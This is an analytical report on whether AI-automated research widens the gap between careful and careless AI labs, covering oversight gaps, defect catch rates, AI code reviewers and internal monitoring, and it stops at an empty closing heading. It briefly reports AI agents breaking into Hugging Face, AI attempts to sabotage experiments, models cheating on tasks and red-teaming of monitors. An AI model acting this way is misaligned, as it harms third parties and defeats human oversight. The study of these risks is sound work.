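# Will AI-accelerated research widen the gap between careful and careless AI labs?

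## What would it mean for the gap between careful and careless labs to widen?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, now do this on a large scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

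Labs differ in how much of their work they check before they rely on it. Some people expect automation to make those differences matter more, because a lab that checks little can now produce unchecked work much faster. Others expect the differences to matter less, because AI can also check work. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because "the gap" can mean several things and partly because no study has directly measured how automation affects any of them.

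### From an idea to a released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides building a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, then pre-train a model on it, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. In system integration, they combine it with other components, such as a chat interface or a filter that blocks harmful content. They then deploy the system to their own staff or to outsiders, and afterwards monitor and update it.

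Most research at a lab aims to improve one of these stages. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), build the infrastructure to try the improvement at scale, and merge what works into a core training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes roughly this process, and lists catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training as a step.

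Suppose a researcher thinks a new filter would give better training data. The researcher writes the filter or has a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code on its own) do it. Someone other than the author reviews the change before it joins the shared codebase. The team then trains small models with and without the filter and compares their scores, and somebody judges whether the comparison was fair. If the result holds up, managers decide whether to spend computing power on a larger test and then on the main training run. Staff and software monitor that run for crashes and for signs that the model has learned to cheat on its tasks. During post-training, developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. The company's staff then use the model themselves before the company decides whether to release it to the public.

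An error can enter at any of these points, and it is harder to fix the later the lab finds it. A flaw that a reviewer spots can be easy to fix. One that reaches a trained model may force the lab to retrain, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, or the lab may never detect it. An escaped defect is a flaw that passes review and testing and reaches a model, an experiment or a product. The catch rate is the share of defects that review and testing find.

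Automation does not reach every step equally. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, splits a frontier lab's work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task, and a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Much of the argument about care concerns that approval and how well the person giving it understands the work.

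### What counts as careful

"Careful lab" and "careless lab" are shorthand for AI developers that check more, or less, of their work before relying on it. The terms describe what a lab's staff do on an ordinary day, and its reputation or mission statement is at best indirect evidence of that. The same lab can be careful in one activity and careless in another. For example, it might test its releases thoroughly but barely review its experiment code.

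The simplest thing to measure is the share of work that somebody reviews. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies randomly sample AI-generated code changes and analyses. For each item, the company would record whether a human reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, which defects were found, how severe they were and when they were found. The timing matters because review has worked if it catches a defect and failed if the defect reaches production. The paper concedes that one company may count a quick glance as review and another only a detailed audit.

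Bodkin and colleagues go further, arguing that approving work without understanding it is meaningless. They would have independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If those people could not, work on it would stop until they had corrected the failure. They know of no frontier lab that has committed to such a rule. A lab could therefore report that humans approve all of its code and still, by this standard, check very little of it.

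A model that a lab uses internally to write code and run experiments can do damage without any member of the public using it, and rules that apply only at public release don't cover this period. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The lab showed care by watching the model and acting on what it saw, but its tests before internal use were not good enough.

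Incident reports are harder to interpret, because a lab that monitors its models more closely will find more incidents. Chan and colleagues want companies to log every case in which an AI system tries to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, and to note how it was detected, how severe it was and why it happened. A long log may come from a lab with bad models or from one with good monitoring, and a lab may have an empty log only because it didn't look for incidents.

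Finally, someone must have the authority to delay a training run or release and be willing to use it. OpenAI states that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. An actual pause is better evidence of willingness than a policy that allows one, but this pause followed a break-in, so it is weak evidence that the company would stop on a warning sign alone.

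### Practice, speed and harm

People who predict that the gap between careful and careless labs will widen may mean any of three differences: how much the labs check their work (the practice gap), how fast they progress (the speed gap), or how much damage their errors do (the harm gap). One of these gaps can widen without the others.

If two labs both produce five times as much work without changing how they check it, the practice gap stays the same and neither lab gains on the other, but the careless lab now lets through many more flaws than the careful one. If the careless lab instead installs an automated code reviewer, the practice gap narrows, at least for anyone who counts automated review as review. But if the lab then feels free to ship faster, it may still take the lead and do more total damage than before.

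The speed gap can favour either side, because checks take time and computing power but bugs take time too. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. The restriction therefore redirected most of that computing power. However, chip use doesn't measure progress, and the other work may have been worth less to the company than the work it replaced.

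A lab's speed affects how much harm it can do, because the leading lab has the most capable models and an error in a more capable model can do more damage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* welcomes the idea of slowing AI development but warns that a slowdown which "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. This warning is about which labs lead, and it could be true even if no lab changed how much it checks.

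### Absolute and relative gaps

Even for a single gap, whether it widens can depend on how we measure it. The invented figures below show the number of serious failures in a year at two labs, each making 1,000 changes to its systems before automation and 5,000 after.

| | Careful lab | Careless lab | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 5 | 20 | 15 | 4 to 1 |
| After, with the same failure rates | 25 | 100 | 75 | 4 to 1 |
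| After, with lower failure rates at both | 15 | 45 | 30 | 3 to 1 |

The difference grows from 15 failures to 75, but the ratio stays at 4 to 1, and the failure rates per change stay at 0.5% for the careful lab and 2% for the careless one. Two people can accept these numbers and still disagree about whether the gap widened.

In the last row, both labs have become safer per change, with failure rates of 0.3% for the careful lab and 0.9% for the careless one. The careless lab has improved more, so the gap has narrowed as a ratio. But the careless lab now causes 30 more failures a year than the careful one, up from 15, and both labs do more damage than before.

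Absolute figures seem a better guide to harm than the ratio between the labs, because a steady ratio doesn't help the people a failure hurts. This is clearest for rare disasters. Suppose each serious failure has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a catastrophe. Before automation, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.5% at the careful lab and 2% at the careless one. After automation, with 25 and 100 failures, it is about 2.5% and 9.5%. The gap grows from 1.5 percentage points to 7, even though neither lab has become less careful.

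Ratios and rates suit a different question, whether automation changes how labs' habits compare, because they remove the effect of the growth in volume that all labs share. They also need a denominator, which a list of public incidents does not provide.

### The oversight gap

The gaps described so far are between labs, but Chan and colleagues also define an oversight gap within a single lab. In their definition, an actor has oversight of AI research to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight that the lab actually achieves.

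Automation raises the demand for oversight when AI systems produce more code, experiments and decisions per week, when they make errors that people would not make, or when faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. It lowers the capacity for oversight when a lab employs fewer researchers, or when those who remain lose touch with the details. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Automation can also make oversight easier, because AI agents leave extensive logs, software can watch them continuously in a way that human staff would not accept, and AI reviewers may be cheaper or better than human ones. It frees researchers' time for oversight too, although Chan and colleagues observe that researchers may spend that time making models more capable, which raises demand again.

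An organisation can have the capacity for oversight but leave it unused because of cost or negligence. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who research AI governance, say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Cases where those safeguards were ready for use are examples of unused capacity.

Suppose two labs each need 100 hours of oversight a week and could supply 80. The careful lab uses 75 and the careless lab 40, so their oversight gaps are 25 and 60 hours. Automation then doubles the need to 200 hours, and better tools double the possible supply to the equivalent of 160. If the careful lab uses 150 and the careless lab stays at 40, their oversight gaps become 50 and 160 hours. The difference between the labs grows from 35 hours to 110, even though both had the same tools. If instead the tools run by default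 and both labs reach 150, that difference disappears, but the careful lab's own oversight gap still doubles.

In practice, nobody can fill in these numbers. Chan and colleagues decline to say how much oversight is enough, because actors trade it off differently against cost and productivity. They track changes in demand for oversight instead of its level. Data on the other terms is also scarce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) find in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some frontier companies voluntarily track indicators of research automation but report them incompletely and unevenly.

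### The rival answers

People who have thought about the question give four main answers, which differ over what labs will do with their capacity as demand rises.

- The gap widens, because automation multiplies whatever a lab already does. DORA, a research programme on software teams, makes a similar claim about organisations in general when it calls AI an amplifier.
- The gap stays in proportion, because every lab produces more work and more failures at about the same rates as before.
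- The gap closes because the tools carry the care, so that even a lab with weak habits gets much of the checking automatically. At Anthropic an automated reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.
- The gap closes because careful labs get worse, as the volume of AI output overwhelms the human review that set them apart. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck there.

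## How much of their own research have the labs automated?

All four answers depend on how much research the labs have already handed to AI. Most developers publish little or nothing about this. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most, but they count different things. Their figures cover how much work AI does, but not how well anyone checks that work or how much faster research goes.

### Anthropic

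Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. The company counts the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. This is probably an undercount, because the attribution system has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no human wrote.

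The figure also leaves out scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include these. Care with experimental code matters because a flaw in it can produce a wrong research result even if the code never reaches a product.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to track how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic measures AI's contribution to research on Epoch AI's scale and says Claude "leads" a task when it reaches level 4, with a human supervising.

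The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. On this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Chan and colleagues' paper on an intelligence explosion gives 1% for March. More than 90% of the work was rated at the level where AI "collaborates" or higher, and Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

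The rise from 1% to 26% may make the change look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have raised them all to that level. Anthropic also used its own model to rate how much that model does, so any bias in those ratings affects the 26% figure.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now build tools to keep track of their agents instead.

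### OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The announcement describes what the system can do, but a lab could have such a system and use it for only a small part of its research.

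*OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, by the Wallstreetcn reporter 龙, summarises figures on actual use from the same post. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday a human put in. Before June, they ran for less time than the humans worked. Anthropic's higher ratio of 6 to 1 doesn't show that it automates more, because Anthropic counted interactive agents across the company, while OpenAI counted all agent running time in research. An hour of agent time also isn't worth a fixed amount of human work.

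OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of task, again using Epoch AI's list. Output grew in every category between January and August, most in writing code for research and infrastructure. Decisions about what to work on, or whether to continue a project, made up a tiny share of the output. That small share fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its priorities, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI measured output in tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and a recommendation to cancel an experiment takes very few.

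Agents still do some kinds of research work much better than others. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A lab that gave agents all three kinds of work with the same light supervision would therefore get very different error rates from each.

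### Google and the other developers

Google has published less. Chan and colleagues' paper on metrics cites 50% as AI's share of new code at Google in early 2026, and the later reports put it at three quarters or more. Google also says that AI plays a part in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". That description would cover both a researcher who asks a chatbot one question and one who hands over a whole project.

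Outside evaluators can sometimes see more. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. The list doesn't include xAI or any Chinese developer.

Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot appear to have published no figures comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so outsiders can't compare how much of their research these labs have automated. The lack of figures isn't evidence that they automate less, since any developer can build or buy coding agents.

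### Why code share is not research speed

Suppose a research project takes ten days: four to write code, three to wait for experiments, and three to choose the experiments, check them and interpret the results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the coding takes half a day and the whole project takes 6.5 days, so the research is about 1.5 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would take six days, which is about 1.7 times faster.

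Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a task takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. The share of code written by AI isn't even enough to work out *s*, since AI could write 80% of the code without making coding any faster.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned an engineer to it for that long.

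Staff surveys are also an imperfect measure, because people may overestimate how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

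Researchers also disagree about how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to boost its staff about ten times more than it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of the researchers' labour would be enough. A true fourfold gain would nearly double the pace of progress by Redwood's estimate, but would make a much smaller difference by Anthropic's.

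A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with extensive access to internal data, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

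METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

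The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Including other developers' models gives 1.4, which METR says may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Automation may also speed up AI research most on tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

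Still, this is much better evidence of a speed-up than the share of code written by AI. But it covers only one lab, and no outsider appears to have made a comparable measurement at another, so nobody can say whether automation has widened the speed gap between any two labs.

### Do the labs that check most also automate most?

Public data are insufficient to answer this. Answering it would require measures of both automation and checking, defined the same way across a reasonable number of labs. At present, two labs publish detailed automation figures, and their definitions differ.

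Even for a single lab, Anthropic, the figures on checking are incomplete. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 a real-time monitor assessed more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most serious, or one in 2,000, go to a human. A low blocking rate, like a short incident log, could mean either that there was little to catch or that much was missed, and readers can't tell which without the monitor's catch rate. METR has red-teamed the internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, looking for ways past the monitors, but two labs are too few to reveal a pattern.

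Differences in which labs publish would also bias any comparison. A lab needs detailed logs of its agents to measure either automation or oversight, so only labs that keep such logs can report on them. The labs that publish would then look both highly automated and well monitored, even if the others had automated just as much with no monitoring.

Labs' public reports can also lag behind what they know. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework treats a doubling caused by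 AI as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it.

Labs have a commercial reason for this secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders who look only at released models may miss the acceleration. The results for internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support that explanation.

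### Measurements that would settle it

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Four would be most useful for finding out whether automation and checking are correlated.

| Metric | What the lab would record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | Hours that staff spend on each activity, from time-tracking software | Whether time saved on coding goes into review |
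| AI use in high-stakes decisions | A survey after each major decision, such as starting a training run or deploying a model | How far people still make and understand these decisions |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated code and analyses, sorted by how much oversight each item had | Whether the lab's review catches errors |
| Staff surveys | Self-reported AI use and productivity gains, by team and type of task | Whether safety staff gain as much as capability staff |

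These measures are most useful together. Suppose the AI-led share of a lab's work rises from 10% to 40%, while total output and review hours stay the same. Each hour of review now has to cover four times as much AI-led work. Retrospectives would show whether more defects escape as a result, or whether better tools have compensated for the thinner review. The same data from several labs could show whether the labs that review more keep their defect rates down as they automate.

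Surveys are the weakest of the four. METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. Comparisons between teams may be more reliable than the absolute numbers, because much of the error cancels out if safety and capability researchers overrate AI's help by similar amounts.

Chan and colleagues consider time allocation and the survey of high-stakes decisions among the most feasible places for companies to start, although time-tracking raises privacy concerns. They also recommend an easy step, listing which actions AI systems may take with and without human approval. Retrospectives take the most effort, because a company must tag its AI-generated work and trace defects back to it, but they are the only one of the four that directly measures whether checking works.

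Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of these metrics confidentially, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. Aggregates would protect trade secrets but hide the gap between labs. If one lab reviews 90% of its AI-generated code and an equally large lab reviews 10%, the average is 50%, the same as if both reviewed half.

Comparing the labs therefore requires someone to see each company's figures. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk-assessment teams, to verify its safety practices and monitor metrics like these. Evaluators with the same access at a second lab could start to compare the two.

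## How can automation multiply a difference in checking, and when does it erase one?

A simple formula gives the number of flaws that get past a lab's checks:

escaped defects = changes × defect rate × (1 − catch rate)

Automation raises the number of changes at every lab that uses it. Its effect on the gap between two labs depends mainly on whether their catch rates fall as the number of changes grows.

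Suppose two labs each make 1,000 changes a week, and 5% of the changes are defective. The careful lab catches 90% of its 50 defects and misses 5, while the careless lab catches 60% and misses 20. With AI, each lab then makes 5,000 changes a week, 250 of them defective. The table shows four possible outcomes. These numbers and all later ones about the two labs are illustrative.

| Case | Catch rates (careful, careless) | Escapes (careful, careless) | Difference | Ratio |
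|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 90%, 60% | 5, 20 | 15 | 4 |
| (a) Both labs scale their review with output | 90%, 60% | 25, 100 | 75 | 4 |
| (b) Only the careful lab scales its review | 90%, 12% | 25, 220 | 195 | 8.8 |
| (c) Neither lab scales its human review | 18%, 12% | 205, 220 | 15 | 1.07 |
| (d) Both replace human review with the same AI reviewer | 85%, 85% | 37.5, 37.5 | 0 | 1 |

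A lab that doesn't scale its review still finds as many defects a week as before, 45 at the careful lab and 30 at the careless one. But each lab now has 250 defects a week, so the catch rate falls to 18% at the careful lab and 12% at the careless one.

If the labs have the same output and defect rate, the ratio of the careless lab's missed defects to the careful lab's is (1 − careless catch rate) / (1 − careful catch rate). The number of changes cancels out, so extra volume can't alter the ratio by itself. The ratio grows only if the careful lab's review capacity keeps up with the added volume better than the careless lab's does.

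The absolute difference is easier to widen. It equals the number of changes × the defect rate × the difference in catch rates, so it grows with the number of changes unless the catch rates converge. After a fivefold rise in output, the difference stays at 15 defects a week only if the 30-point lead in catch rate shrinks to 6 points, as it does in case (c). The careful lab then lets through 205 defects a week, which is 15 fewer than the careless lab but too many for it to be called careful.

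### Where real companies fall

There are signs of case (c) across the software industry. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per proposed change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that developers are stretched thin and that many changes "get skims rather than deep reads".

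Other companies have expanded their checks. When the number of changes it merged each month more than doubled, Spotify responded by changing its testing, monitoring of running software and ability to undo bad releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

Anthropic now combines cases (b) and (d). Jason Clinton, its deputy security chief, explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that staff sort code by risk and reserve human review for regulated or critical parts. Several AI agents, each with a narrow focus, review every proposed change, and people check a risk-weighted sample of the automated approvals. New AI reviewers start in a trial mode where a person must approve their comments, and security staff try to get malicious changes past them.

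Sorting changes by risk can preserve a gap that the total number of defects hides. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 changes affect critical code. At the careful lab, both people and AI review these changes and catch 90% of the defects, while AI alone reviews the other 4,000 and catches 50%. The careless lab uses AI alone for everything. In total, 105 defects escape at the careful lab and 125 at the careless one, but in critical code the numbers are 5 and 25.

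### How many defects AI reviewers find

Case (d) assumes an AI reviewer that catches 85% of defects. Catch rates in the published tests are much lower, mostly because those tests use defects that are hard to find.

Shen and colleagues had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and write and run their own tests. Opus, the largest of the three models, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. No model at any setting accepted fewer. These rates may overstate the reviewers' errors, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

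In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had an OpenAI model audit short Python functions written by a small Claude model. The functions had passed the tests visible to the Claude model but failed hidden ones. The auditor caught 10.7% of these defects in a single reading and 30% across eight readings. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether review agents could spot known bugs in the changes that had introduced them to open-source projects. The best agents found about a third. Google's commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A lab that chose its reviewer by how much developers liked the comments could therefore end up with one that misses most bugs.

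| Study | Defects under review | Share found | False alarms on sound work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Wrong patches that pass standard tests | 33% to 55% for Opus, depending on effort | 9% over all models and settings |
| Dong, general code | Faulty functions that pass visible tests | 30% in eight readings | 16% |
| Dong, scientific code | Faulty steps in research programs | 73% in eight readings | 36% |
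| Pereira and colleagues | Known bugs in open-source projects | 8% to about 33% | Not measured |

These shares aren't a whole lab's catch rates, because ordinary tests have often removed the easier defects first. If a lab's tests catch 70% of all defects and an AI reviewer catches half of the rest, the lab catches 85%, as in case (d). A lab with the same reviewer whose tests catch only 20% would catch 60%. (In practice it would probably do somewhat better, since weak tests leave more easy defects for the reviewer.) If each lab produced 250 defects a week, 37.5 would escape at the first and 100 at the second. Using the same AI reviewer therefore closes the gap only if the labs' other checks are also alike.

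More serious bugs may be easier to find. When Pereira and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own reviews, the two strongest models caught 46% and 49% of high-severity defects but only 26% to 27% of medium-severity ones. The study's models are also older than the ones labs now use. Even so, Pereira and colleagues advise companies to use review agents to assist human reviewers, and not to let the agents decide alone which code changes to accept.

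An AI reviewer can catch defects that even good human review misses. Anthropic thinks automated review would have caught a third of past claude.ai bugs, and those bugs had all escaped its checks at the time. If people catch 90% of defects and AI catches a third of what they miss, the total rises to about 93%. But Anthropic's estimate doesn't show how many defects would escape if AI replaced the people.

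### The same tool with different settings

A lab's own choices, such as the effort setting that Shen and colleagues varied, also affect how much its AI reviewer catches. When Dong added one sentence to the auditor's instructions telling it to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, it flagged 25 of 56 defective functions instead of 10. The added sentence may also have increased false alarms, and Dong could not establish that the extra flags led to better code after revision.

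The price of the AI itself seems unlikely to stop a careless lab from using it to review changes. Shen and colleagues' 270 Opus reviews cost $23.30, or about nine cents each. At that price, reviewing 5,000 changes a week would cost about $430, although a frontier lab's changes are often larger than the patches in that study.

False alarms take more work, because somebody has to investigate them. Suppose an AI reviewer with Dong's figures for general code, a 30% catch rate and 16% false alarms, reads the 5,000 changes. It flags 75 of the 250 defective changes and 760 of the 4,750 sound ones, so about one flagged change in eleven is actually defective. A lab in a hurry might ignore the flags or tell the reviewer to raise fewer.

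OpenAI's automated code reviewer reads every proposed change inside the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately gave up some of the reviewer's catch rate to reduce false alarms, because people bypass a noisy tool. They want it to comment only when the damage a comment is likely to prevent outweighs the time to check it and the harm from a possible false alarm. Such a reviewer may well catch more problems in practice than a thorough one that everyone ignores. They also report, without giving a number, that fewer merged changes now need follow-up bug fixes, and they call over-reliance on a clean review "a serious risk".

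Anthropic tried to make the flags more reliable. Its agents must now write a proof that a finding is valid, and the share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. This figure doesn't measure what share of defects the reviewer catches.

### Reviewing research as well as code

Much of a lab's research consists of data and experimental results, where a mistake may not crash anything. Dong also tested auditing of this material by planting errors in it.

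Dong compared an AI auditor with an ordinary program that checks whether the numbers in a report match the results file and the log of the run. The program flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch. In another 25 reports, the same wrong result appeared in all three places, so there was no mismatch to find. The program flagged none of these, while the AI auditor flagged 23.

The AI auditor flagged 65 of 140 faulty data items, and a checking program built from each dataset's documentation flagged 92. Together they flagged 112. If two labs used the same AI auditor but only one also wrote the checking program, that lab would catch 80% of the faulty items and the other would catch 46%. Writing the program requires someone to document what the data should look like, which is dull work that a careless lab is likely to skip.

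Scientific code was harder to audit without false alarms. When Dong gave the auditor a whole research problem as its task, it flagged 88% of the defective steps but also 69% of the correct ones. It sometimes flagged a correct step because that step alone didn't solve the whole problem. When the task named the specific step, the auditor flagged 73% of the defective steps and 36% of the correct ones. Some of the remaining false alarms may be real defects that the benchmark's tests missed.

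### Shared blind spots

If two reviewers each miss 40% of defects and their mistakes are independent, 16% of defects get past both. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second reviewer catches nothing new and 40% get past both. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review is closer to the second case when the author and reviewer come from the same model family, because the two models share an architecture, training data and reward signal. A lab with 250 defects a week might expect its two AI reviewers to miss 40, but they could miss as many as 100.

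This matters because labs tend to review their models' code with their own models. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer consistently caught a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code. Developers also changed their code after 53% of its comments on human-written changes, compared with 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by AI. Shared blind spots could explain both results, but bugs in AI-written code may also be harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues still conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code.

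Dong found a larger difference on scientific code, where the model that had written the code had a catch rate 47 percentage points lower than the auditor from another company. However, that model was small, so it may have been worse at reviewing any code. On general code, a stronger Claude model also blocked far fewer defective functions than the OpenAI auditor did. But when Dong also counted concerns that the models rated too minor to block the code, the Claude model had raised concerns about 59% of the defective functions, against 35% for the OpenAI auditor. The Claude model's low catch rate therefore came at least partly from a higher bar for blocking.

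A model from another company isn't always a better reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and the same model or another corrected them without running the code.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
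| Codex GPT-5.5 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Codex improved its own work considerably when it reviewed it, so a model can find many of its own mistakes. But its reviews made Claude's work worse, even though the two models come from different companies. The reviewer's strength relative to the author seems to matter at least as much as its independence. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a controlled test that would compare same-model, related and independent reviewers on defects planted in realistic code changes.

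Clinton says that Anthropic's specialised review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but gives no data. Separate instructions and contexts should help one agent catch what another missed, but they can't remove a weakness that all the agents acquired in training. Another developer's model might not share that weakness, but a frontier lab may be reluctant to send its training code to a competitor's model.

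Reviewers miss some defects because the specification is incomplete. Dong's first three groups of auditors all missed the same 57 defective functions. Two AI raters judged that 44 of these involved behaviour the written specification had never settled. If nobody has written down what the code should do, a reviewer can check only whether it looks reasonable. Labs that specify their experiments precisely can therefore catch more errors with the same AI reviewer.

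### Flaws that pass to the next model

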